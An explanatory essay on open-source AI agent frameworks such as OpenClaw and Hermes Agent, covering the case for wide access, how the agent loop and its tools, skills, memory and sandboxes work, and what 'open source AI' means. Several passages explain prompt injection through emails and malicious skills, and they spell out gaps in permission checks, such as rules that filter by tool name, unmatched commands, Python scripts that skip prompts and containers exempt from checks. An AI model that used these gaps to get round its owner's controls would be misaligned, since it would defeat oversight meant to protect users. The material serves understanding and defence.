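# Open-source AI agents and the case for making powerful AI widely accessible

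## Models, agents and the argument for wide access

An open-source agent framework is free software that connects a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tools like a web browser, a mailbox and a calendar. The framework lets the model's text trigger actions on a computer. Many people who build these frameworks think powerful AI should be cheap, open and available to everyone, and that a handful of companies or governments should not decide who gets it.

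### Language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. It writes a whole answer by predicting one token after another, and it can write computer commands the same way because they are also text. Providers usually charge for both the tokens a user sends and the tokens the model returns.

A model's weights store what it has learned. They are the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds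 of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate and much smaller job. When someone asks for a travel itinerary, the model computes a reply from its existing weights without changing them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help. A model is very expensive to make but almost free to copy, and much of the dispute about openness stems from that difference.

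Most people who use an AI model don't have a copy of it. They use it through a website or an app, or their software sends requests to it through an API, a paid connection to a model on another company's computers. A shop might build a customer service chatbot this way. The company that runs the model sets the price, and it can refuse certain requests or close the shop's account.

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), open-weight models are cheaper and more flexible, but harder to control after release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models.

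### From model to agent

A language model on its own only returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act towards a goal and see the results. United Nations University contrasts agents with older chatbots, which it calls "fundamentally passive" because they responded to each message and then did nothing until the user typed again.

Checking in for a flight is one of the tasks that the makers of the framework OpenClaw advertise. A chatbot can only explain how to check in, but an agent can do it for the user. The user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to check them in for tomorrow's flight and note the boarding time. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox for the booking, and the software around the model runs the search and returns the email. The model's next outputs direct the software to open the airline's page, fill in the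 form and add an entry to the calendar. Its last output is a short reply to the user. Because the agent has read private mail, given a passenger's details to a website and changed a calendar, its errors can do more harm than a chatbot's.

The software around the model is the agent framework, also called a harness. It runs the loop, supplies tools and memory, and enforces any permissions the user has set. Bengio and Clare's report calls roughly the same layer "scaffolding".

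An agent needs a framework and a model, and either can be open or closed. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, both are closed. OpenClaw is an open framework, but many people run it with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, paying by the token or through a subscription. It also works with an open-weight model on the user's own machine. OpenClaw lists hosted, subscription and local models as equal choices, and according to the documentation for Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, a rival framework, it too works with any model the user can connect to. Conversely, a business can build a closed product around open weights that it downloaded for free. People can also use open-weight models without running them on their own machines, because hosting companies sell access through APIs.

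Public discussion often confuses open-source agents with open-source models. OpenClaw is an agent and contains no model, but Fortune (2026) called it "an open-source model" and saw it as a philosophical challenge to the established order in AI. A user who installs OpenClaw and connects it to a closed model gains control over the agent's files, memory and rules, but still depends on a large company for the model. Choosing an open-weight model removes that dependence but sacrifices some ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about three to six months behind closed ones on the most demanding tests of agents.

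### A short history of open agents

AutoGPT was the first open agent to become widely known. Its code repository dates from 16 March 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. AutoGPT's stated aim is to make AI "accessible to everyone", both to use and to build with. The repository's tags include GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, so the open framework relied on OpenAI's API for much of its work. Programmers could build their own agents using libraries of ready-made parts, such as LangChain and the related LangGraph.

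OpenClaw reached many more people. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. It went through several names, including "Clawd", which Steinberger dropped after lawyers for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, objected. In the January 2026 post introducing the current name, OpenClaw explained "open" as "Open source, open to everyone, community-driven". In February Steinberger announced on the blog steipete that he was joining OpenAI to work on "bringing agents to everyone", and that the next goal was an agent "that even my mum can use". The project itself went to a non-profit foundation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

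Hermes Agent followed in February 2026. It comes from Nous Research, a New York laboratory that also trains models, and its selling point is that it writes new instructions for itself as it learns a user's tasks. It later overtook OpenClaw on one ranking of agents by daily token use, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*.

### The argument in five premises

Nous Research states the view behind these projects most plainly. Its mission is "to create and proliferate open access to intelligence", and it adds that powerful systems ought to belong to "the many rather than the privileged few". On another page of its website, about human rights and freedoms, it commits itself to the "unrestricted availability and use" of open-source language models. Read literally, unrestricted use goes further than open access, which is compatible with some rules about what people may do with a model.

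The view is no longer confined to small laboratories. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which supports a version of it. Slogans and letters tend to leave out steps in the argument. The full case has five premises.

1. *Capable agents give their users real power and benefit.* An agent that sorts a mailbox saves its owner time. One that writes software or argues with an insurer gives a person on their own some of what used to require staff. Among the users whose praise appears on OpenClaw's website, one credits it with submitting health reimbursements and finding doctors' appointments. If agents were toys, it would hardly matter who had them. If they are as useful as this premise has it, many people are going without: in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues noted that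 over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

2. *If a few providers control access, they also control who benefits.* The provider of a closed model can raise its price, refuse a type of task, withdraw from a country or retire a version that customers have built their work around. The expense of training keeps the number of providers at the frontier small, so a user whom one of them turns away may have few places to go. Nothing here assumes bad motives. An ordinary commercial decision can cut off people who had no say in it, and so can an order from a government to a company within its reach.

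3. *Open frameworks and open models make access cheaper and harder to withdraw.* The part about price rests on competition. Nobody can charge a licence fee for a framework that is free to copy, and several hosts can offer the same open-weight model and undercut one another. The part about withdrawal rests on possession: people who hold the code and the weights can go on using them after the developer changes its terms or goes out of business. An open framework with a closed model behind it secures only half of this, because the model's provider can still shut the connection.

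4. *Open development makes AI better and safer.* The idea comes from open-source software, meaning software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code for any purpose. Outsiders read the code, report faults and send in repairs. For a framework, that could mean more tools and quicker security fixes. For a model, it could mean that independent researchers examine the weights themselves, where a closed model would show them only its answers. The premise needs more than permission to look, though. Enough competent people have to do the looking, and somebody has to act on what they find.

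5. *The harm that openness adds is smaller than the gain, or society can manage it without restricting access.* Much depends on the word "adds". Researchers speak of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define in the same report as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a fraudster can get the same letters from ten other models, an eleventh changes little. The first model to put a new kind of attack within a beginner's reach changes a great deal. The second half of the premise is a fallback for cases where the added harm is large. Defences elsewhere, such as faster repair of vulnerable software or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, might contain the damage and leave the model available to everyone.

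Some of these premises matter more to the argument than others. Someone could reject the claim that open development improves AI and still want wide access for fairness or as protection against concentrated power. But if openness does more harm than good and no defence can contain the harm, the case for wide access fails, however useful agents are and however few companies control them. The balance of harm and good may also vary between releases, since a framework, a small open-weight model and a frontier model add quite different things to what people can already do.

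Opponents of unrestricted release commonly accept that agents are useful and that concentrated control is dangerous. Their argument starts from the permanence that advocates value. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse and warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. The victims of fraud, a cyberattack or, at worst, an engineered disease never chose to use the model, so opponents argue that the benefit to its users cannot settle whether to release it. With a closed service, the developer can watch for abuse, cut off abusers and correct a faulty model for every customer at once. Such a service can also be cheap and reach many people, so wide use does not require releasing the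 weights. Opposing unrestricted release does not mean calling for a ban. Anthropic, which did not sign the July letter, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

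## How an open-source agent framework works

To check in for a flight, as in the earlier example, an agent goes several times through a short loop that is much the same in every framework. Hermes Agent has about 25,000 automated tests, according to Nous Research's *Architecture*, and most of its code is outside the loop, handling connections to chat apps, storage, permissions and the differences between model providers.

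### The loop

```
messages = saved conversation + new request
repeat:
    prompt = instructions + skill list + memory + messages
    output = model(prompt, tool descriptions)
    if output has no tool call: save it, send it to the user, stop
    for each tool call in output:
        if permitted(call): result = run(call)
        else: result = "refused, because ..."
        messages = messages + call + result
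    if the step or time limit is reached: stop
```

The prompt is all the text the model receives on each pass. Hermes puts the parts that rarely change at the top: the agent's identity, guidance on tools and the list of skills. Files about the current project follow, then memory, the user's profile and the time. This order saves money because providers often charge less when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. For the same reason, Hermes avoids changing its standing instructions mid-conversation.

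The framework sends the model a description of each tool along with the prompt, including the tool's name, purpose and arguments. To call a tool, the model outputs a short structured passage that names it and fills in the arguments. The framework parses the passage, finds the tool in its own list and checks whether the rules allow the call. If they don't, the framework returns the refusal to the model as text, as it would a result, and the model can try something else in its next output. When the model calls several tools at once and none of them needs the user, Hermes runs them at the same time and then puts the results back in their original order, as Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* explains.

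The framework has to stop the loop if the model keeps trying a method that doesn't work. Hermes limits the number of passes for each job and adds a warning to the prompt when few remain. OpenClaw has a time limit, which OpenClaw's *Agent loop* puts at 48 hours by default. OpenClaw also allows only one run at a time in each conversation, so two messages sent in quick succession can't start runs that overwrite each other's records.

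Long jobs run into the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. As a conversation approaches that limit, Hermes tries to save important points to memory, then replaces the middle of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent part. The summary loses detail, so an instruction the user gave halfway through may no longer be in the prompt an hour later.

### One task, pass by pass

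Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent over Telegram to find a printing firm's March invoice and file it with the year's accounts.

On the first pass, the model receives the standing instructions, the descriptions of tools and skills, a line from memory naming the folder where the shop keeps its accounts, and the request. It outputs a call to the mail search tool with the firm's name and the month. The rules allow searches, so the framework runs the call and finds two emails, each with a PDF attached.

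The second prompt is the first one plus the call and the two search results. Both emails look like the invoice, so the model outputs a call to read them. The third prompt adds their full text, in which the printer explains that the second PDF corrects a mistake in the first. The model then outputs a call to save the second PDF in the accounts folder under "2026/March". The call fails because nobody has created a folder for March yet.

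The framework includes the error message in the fourth prompt. The model then outputs a command that creates the folder and saves the file there. The framework checks the command, runs it and records that it worked. On the fifth pass, the model returns a sentence telling the shopkeeper which invoice it filed and where. Because this output contains no tool call, the framework saves the conversation, sends the sentence to Telegram and stops.

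The model never had direct access to the mailbox or the disk. It also kept nothing between passes, so the framework sent it the search results four times. This repetition is one reason agents use so many more tokens than chatbots. The printer's emails arrived in the same prompt as the shopkeeper's request, so if one had contained instructions aimed at the agent, the model might have followed them. This weakness is known as prompt injection.

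### Tools, skills and memory

Hermes comes with more than 70 tools, including ones for web search, files, a browser and the terminal. The terminal is the most powerful, because a model that can run shell commands can do most of what the other tools do. Removing other tools therefore does little to restrict an agent that can still use the terminal. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that its tool rules filter by name and not by effect, so an owner who forbids the "write" tool but allows shell commands hasn't made the agent read-only.

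A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task. The main file is called SKILL.md. The folder may also contain reference documents, templates and scripts, which the agent opens only when it needs them, as Nous Research's *Work with Skills* shows. A skill for the shopkeeper might explain how to recognise a corrected invoice and how to name the file. The prompt holds only a list of skills until the model loads one, so an agent can have dozens without filling its prompt.

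People can write skills by hand or download them from public collections. Hermes also has a /learn command that tells the agent to write a skill from a web page or a folder of documents, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. Both frameworks can load skills written by strangers, including malicious skills.

*OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (Shrijal, 2026) describes two small memory files that Hermes loads into every conversation, one for things the agent has learned and one for facts about the user. They are deliberately small so that the agent has to choose what to keep. Hermes stores older conversations in a database, which it can search by keyword without calling a model. OpenClaw also keeps memory in plain text files and conversations in a database, according to Kanerika's *OpenClaw Architecture*.

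The model's weights don't change during this process. Nous Research advertises an agent that "grows with you", and that growth happens in text files on the user's computer. The user can read those files, correct them and use them with a different model.

### Gateways, schedules, sub-agents and sandboxes

The gateway is a program that runs all the time and connects the agent to messaging apps. When a message arrives, the Hermes gateway checks that the sender is on the owner's list, finds the earlier conversation, starts the loop and returns the answer through the same app. The computer running the gateway has to stay on. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a laptop for testing and an old desktop or a small rented server for permanent use.

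Scheduled jobs make an agent seem to act on its own initiative. Hermes checks a list of jobs on a timer. When a job is due, it starts a new agent with no conversation history, gives it the job's instructions and any attached skills, and sends the result to the chosen app. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* makes the same point about OpenClaw, summarizing it as "inputs + state + a loop".

An agent can also start sub-agents, each running its own copy of the loop. In Hermes, every sub-agent has a separate conversation and terminal, so a sub-agent can read forty web pages without putting them all into the main agent's prompt. Sub-agents' passes through the loop count toward the main agent's limit, so delegating work doesn't get around that limit.

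A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent's commands run. It is often a container, which has its own file system and normally can't reach the rest of the computer. In OpenClaw, only the tools run inside the sandbox, while the gateway stays outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls this a real limit on damage but "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also doesn't protect a mailbox that the agent can log in to.

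Finally, the model is a setting that the user can change. In Hermes, the user types `hermes model` and picks one, and the framework looks up the provider's address, the user's key and the provider's request format. It can switch to a second provider if the first fails. Skills, memory and schedules stay the same, so a user whose provider closes their account can continue with another model, though how well the agent works will depend on the new model.

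### Shared standards

Without a common standard, someone would have to write a separate connection between each framework and each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, removes most of this work. A company or volunteer writes an MCP server, a small program that sits in front of a service such as a calendar or a customer database. When a framework connects, the server returns a list of its tools with descriptions, which the framework passes to the model. If the model outputs a call to a tool, the framework forwards the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. One server can therefore work with every framework that supports MCP, including OpenClaw and Hermes.

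When many servers are connected, their descriptions can crowd out everything else in the prompt. Shrijal reports that Hermes can hide the descriptions behind three search tools and load each description only when the model needs it. MCP also leaves open how far the user should trust a server. Hermes lets the owner mark a server as untrusted, which prevents its tools from changing anything without permission. A server that costs money can also have a spending limit.

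In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. The payments company Block contributed its agent framework, goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file where programmers write instructions for coding agents. The foundation manages money and membership, while each project's maintainers still make the technical decisions. No single company can now close MCP or change its terms. But the largest paying members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so companies that sell closed models also help fund standards that make it easier for customers to switch away from those models.

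Both frameworks use the same open format for skills, which makes it fairly easy to move between them. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration* describes a script that copies an OpenClaw user's memory, skills, messaging settings and approved commands into Hermes. The script copies passwords and keys only if the user asks it to.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent compared

The two frameworks have grown so alike that most older comparisons are wrong. They now differ mainly in how they are organised and how they behave by default.

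| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | TypeScript | Python |
| Organisation | A central gateway holds conversations, tools, passwords and rules | One agent program serves the terminal, chat apps and code editors |
| Several users or agents | People share and hand over conversations | Separate agents with their own memory talk in groups |
| Skills written by the agent | On by default | On by default |
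| Shell commands on the owner's computer | Run without ordinary approval prompts | A second model judges commands that match a list of dangerous patterns |
| Sandbox | Off by default | Optional |

Hermes once stood out for writing its own skills. According to *Skills System*, it may save its method as a skill after completing a task that took five or more tool calls. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* tested this with a broken machine-learning script. Hermes repaired the script and then, without being asked, saved a skill on cleaning data for machine learning. Hermes also archives unused skills. It can merge overlapping ones, but Nous Research leaves merging off by default, and a full sweep typically takes 50 to 100 model calls.

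OpenClaw now does much the same, with more restrictions. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a review that the framework schedules once a conversation has used ten model calls. The review normally starts after 30 seconds of quiet. The framework sends the model a copy of the conversation with one added instruction, to look for a lesson worth keeping. During the review, the model can edit skills but can't run commands or send messages. It may make at most one change, and it needs a reason, such as a correction from the user or a method that worked after trial and error. Most reviews change nothing. The owner can undo any change or have the agent submit drafts for approval.

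The best evidence on whether self-written skills help is discouraging. *SkillsBench* (Li et al., 2026) tested seven combinations of model and framework on 84 tasks from fields such as software and healthcare. Skills written by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but skills that the models wrote for themselves brought no gain on average. However, those models wrote their skills before attempting the task, while Hermes and OpenClaw write them afterwards, when they know what worked. That should be easier, but it needs to be tested separately.

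The difference in permissions has more immediate consequences. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists "full" as the default for commands on the owner's own machine, so they run without the usual prompts. The owner can instead choose one of four stricter options listed in OpenClaw's *Permission modes*: block all commands, allow only those on a list, ask a person about anything not on the list, or have a second model review it first. Since version 2.0, released in August 2026, the owner can also set each conversation to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Conversations without such a setting keep the older, general one, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*.

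Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting system settings. If a command matches, a second model approves it if the risk is low, blocks it if it is clearly dangerous, and otherwise refers it to the user. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes blocks the command. No user is present to approve commands in scheduled jobs, so Hermes blocks flagged ones by default. Nous Research's *Security* also describes a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, that Hermes blocks even when the user has turned off every other check.

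Shrijal, who writes for Composio, a company that sells connections for both frameworks, considers the Hermes defaults safer. That seems right for a beginner who doesn't change the settings, but the checks have gaps. A command that matches none of the patterns runs unchecked, and in a local session a Python script can delete files without triggering a prompt. Hermes also skips the pattern checks inside a container, on the grounds that the container already protects the computer. The second model can also make mistakes, whereas a fixed rule treats a given command the same way regardless of what led to it.

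OpenClaw's default suits an owner who knows the risks and wants an agent that acts without asking for approval. Frequent prompts also have a drawback, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. But a project advertised as "open to everyone" will have many users who never open the settings and so keep the default.

### How much the framework contributes

If an agent's abilities come mostly from its framework, free software and a cheap model could give ordinary people most of what the best closed services offer. But if the model matters more, an open framework is a convenient way to use technology that a few companies still control. Experiments can separate the effects of the framework and the model by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

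Some of the largest effects come from changing only the framework. In *Improving Deep Agents with Harness Engineering*, LangChain (2026) kept the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and rewrote the software around it. The changes included a map of the working folder at the start, a reminder to check the work before finishing, and a warning when the model kept editing the same file. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. LangChain found these improvements by studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar work could be smaller.

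Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, found a bigger gap in *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025). The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the researchers' own framework and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's framework for its own models. Kapoor then checked the failures by hand and found that the grading had rejected many correct answers. The corrected score was 95%. A weak framework or a faulty test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

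Changing only the model produces even wider differences. Mini-SWE-agent is a framework of about a hundred lines of Python with one tool, the command line. Its developers, who also run the SWE-bench benchmark, used it in 2025 to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. GPT-4o, from 2024, fixed about 22% of them, GPT-5 fixed 65%, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. The gaps would be much smaller between models released within the same few months.

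In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built special commands for viewing and editing code, because the models of the time handled an ordinary command line badly. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the problems with these commands and 11% without them. A year later the same group dropped the commands and still scored far higher, because newer models no longer needed the help. Frameworks partly compensate for weaknesses in the model, and that help becomes less valuable as models improve. Access to mail, files and a schedule remains valuable, because no model, however good, can file an invoice without a connection to the mailbox.

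In TWiT's interview summary *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out*, Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, argues that smaller models running on people's own machines can handle most everyday tasks if the framework around them is well designed. Nous Research makes an agent framework, so it has an interest in people accepting this claim.

The results for skills in *SkillsBench* are the best support for this view. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's range at the time, solved 11% of the tasks on its own and 27.7% with skills written by people. That beat the 22% that the much larger Opus 4.5 solved without skills, but Opus reached 45.3% with the same skills. Even with skills, Haiku still failed nearly three in four tasks. It is also a closed model, so its score can't show how a model on a home computer would perform.

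Those tasks were harder than sorting mail. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, looked at more routine work by three open agents. They judged, without measuring it, that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the agents' calls to large ones. But a user needs the whole task finished, and a model that handles most single calls well can still fail at many tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a task has *n* steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a five-step task like the invoice succeeds about 77% of the time and a forty-step task about 13%. At 99%, the figures are 95% and 67%.

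Real agents do better than this formula when an error is visible, as the missing folder was, because they can repair it on the next pass. They lose that advantage when an error looks like success. For example, if the model had filed the first invoice and never opened the correction, no tool would have reported a problem. A framework can help by making the agent check its work, as LangChain's reminder did, but the reliability of that check depends on the model.

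Quesnelle's claim is therefore plausible for short, familiar tasks in which mistakes show up quickly, and these may well be most of what people ask of an assistant. The experiments don't support it for long or unfamiliar work. Hermes can accommodate this limit by sending easy steps to a small local model and hard ones to a large model elsewhere. A user who sets it up that way is less affected by a provider's decisions but still needs a provider for the hardest jobs.

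## What "open" and "accessible" mean

Someone who runs Hermes Agent on a small local model and sends the hard jobs to Claude is using an open framework, an open-weight model and a closed model together. Asking which parts the user holds and what they can do with them is more informative than calling the whole setup "open" or "closed".

### The parts that can be open

Developers can publish four parts of an agent separately. The framework's code shows how the agent's loop runs and where it checks permissions, and a programmer can change both. The weights let people run the model on hardware of their choice and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The training code shows how the developer processed the data and trained the model. Without the training data, outsiders can often only guess why the model learned one thing and not another.

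The licence sets what people may do with whatever the developer publishes. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers and others it approved case by case, and a week later somebody leaked them (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Anyone could then run LLaMA, but the leak gave nobody a licence to do so. Some licences allow nearly everything but add a condition. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, added one paragraph to the permissive MIT licence for its earlier model K2. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

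### Two definitions of open source

*The Open Source Definition* (2006) is the usual test for whether software is open. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that also approves licences, maintains its ten criteria. The licence must let people redistribute the program and make modified versions. It can't discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, so a licence that bans business use fails. The program must come with its source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". None of the criteria covers training data, because an ordinary program has none.

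The preferred form is much less clear for a language model, because nobody writes weights by hand the way programmers write source code. The Open Source Initiative addressed this in 2024 with a separate definition for AI. It says an open source AI system must give everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

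Data information is a description of the training data. It must cover all of the data, including anything the developer can't share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that others can download or buy. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because laws that permit training on data often limit sharing it. A hospital that can't get another hospital's patient records could still use a good description of them to build a dataset with the same structure from its own records. The Initiative also says that developers must share any data that anyone may legally copy and reshare, though the definition doesn't state this explicitly.

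Security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the compromise. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, he argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that practitioners don't necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model. Volunteers who worked on the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data. But if people modify models by fine-tuning them, and retraining from scratch is far more expensive, the same reasoning could justify a weaker definition that requires only freely licensed weights and some fine-tuning code.

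The disagreement is partly about what people want to do with a model. A firm that adapts one to draft its letters needs the weights but has little need for the training data. Researchers who study how models learn do need that data. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They relied on the full dataset and on copies of the model saved during training, which developers of open-weight models usually don't release.

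### The dispute over the word "open"

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases for the September edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". But the ten points Mozilla lists as "the OSI definition" are the criteria for software, which don't require a data recipe; only the 2024 definition for AI does. Mozilla's finding must therefore rely on the AI definition, or on that definition's interpretation of the software rule about the "preferred form".

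Whether a model counts as open source depends on the definition. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, but adds that this doesn't make them open source AI. If the definition requires data information, none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's comparison qualifies.

Fully open models exist outside that group. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. According to the Open Source Initiative, when volunteers tried out the 2024 definition, five models passed, including Olmo and Google's T5, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, a model built by more than a thousand volunteers, would probably have passed under a different licence.

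Critics use the word "open-washing" for claims of openness that a release doesn't justify. *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) applies a stricter test than the Open Source Initiative's. It requires the architecture, training code, weights and training data all to be public under licences that allow unrestricted use. Kimi K3 fails this test. When Jasser asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest, it refused to answer. It then built a teaching app about major protests in history that included England's Peasants' Revolt and Gandhi's Salt March but nothing from China.

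Jasser acknowledges that this was one informal test of an app, but it shows what each kind of openness can reveal. Moonshot published the weights two days after the article appeared, so others can now check whether the refusal comes from the app or from the model. They can't determine from the weights alone whether the missing events were never in the training data or whether Moonshot trained the model to avoid them. Jasser also argues that fine-tuning can't restore history that was never in the training data. That goes too far, because users who know that material is missing can add it through further training or put it in the prompt.

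The label also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act treats open source systems differently from others. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) assesses systems on fourteen dimensions, from training datasets to documentation. The European Open Source AI Index likewise scores data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately. Separate scores are more informative than a single verdict, but harder to summarise. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"*, another group has proposed a separate Open Weight Definition to give developers who publish only weights an accurate name for what they offer. *Open Source AI Salons*, a November 2026 post by the Open Source Initiative, reports on the first of a series of meetings about the future of the organisation's AI definition.

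### What access involves

Openness depends on what a developer publishes, while access depends on what a particular person can do. That person must be able to afford the tool and obtain it, which may be impossible in a country the provider doesn't serve. They also need the hardware and skill to run it, or a company that will run it for them. They may also want to understand how it works, change it, and keep using it after the supplier stops supporting it.

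Open models are often easier to obtain than to deploy. Mozilla reported in July that, in a survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models but only 51% had deployed them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributed the gap to missing infrastructure and support. If professional developers have this trouble, most other people will need someone to host the model for them.

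Advocates often call the goal "democratising" AI. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at research papers that used the word this way and found that they mainly meant wider access and use. Three-quarters of the papers stated no goal, and 59% didn't explain how the change would happen.

Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of "democratising AI". Democratising the use of AI means making it easier for many people to use. Democratising its development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising profits means sharing the money it earns, for example through taxes or a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance means giving more of the people affected a say in how AI is used, developed and shared. AutoGPT's stated aim covers both use and development, while Steinberger's goal of an agent for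 non-technical people covers only use.

Progress on one of these can leave the others unchanged. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many people use these models, but far fewer had any part in designing them. When the developers keep the data and training code private, their choices become the defaults for everyone who uses the models.

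Democratic governance can even reduce access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Mainly pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it, but others could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. The public might prefer to let a few licensed laboratories use the tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. They think governance takes precedence over the other three because wider access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

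Advocates of open release can answer that they don't trust whoever would run such a process. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, defended open release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. That is a reasonable fear, but Stability AI was also unelected when it chose to release its model. Publishing weights gives more people control over how they use a model, but no say in the developer's decision to publish it.

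### Five hard cases

The table shows what an ordinary user gets in five cases where openness and access don't match.

| | Afford | Obtain | Run | Understand | Change | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-licensed framework with a closed model | Framework free, model paid | If the provider accepts the user | Yes | Framework only | Framework only | Framework only |
| Free chatbot | Yes | Where the company offers it | Yes | No | Settings only | No |
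| Weights too large for a home computer | Through a host | Yes | Through a host | Partly | With rented hardware | Yes |
| Framework whose licence forbids commercial hosting | Yes | Yes | With some skill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fully open but weaker model | Yes, if small | Yes | If small | As far as anyone can | Yes | Yes |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, share and sell code if they keep the copyright notice. A framework under that licence is open source even if it is useless without a closed model, because the definition of open source covers the program and not the services it connects to. If a model provider closes a user's account, the user can switch to another model, so the value of this kind of openness depends on how many good alternatives exist.

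The free chatbot is not open in any respect, but it probably does more to widen use than any of the others, since a person with a phone and no technical knowledge can start at once. However, the company can end the service, add advertising or limit it to paying customers at any time, and the user has no copy to fall back on.

Kimi K3 has the opposite problem. Willison reports that its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about fifty times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. In practice, most people can't download them. They still benefit from the release, because universities and hosting companies can run the model and Moonshot can't take it away from them. Individuals then have access as long as at least one host finds the model worth running.

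A ban on commercial hosting changes almost nothing for a programmer who runs an agent at home. It mostly affects users who would rather pay someone else to run the agent. Only the developer, or a company with its permission, can sell them that service, so there is little competition to hold down the price. A framework with this ban isn't open source, because the open source definition for software forbids limits on fields of activity. People usually call such code "source-available". An open source licence can instead protect a developer by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms.

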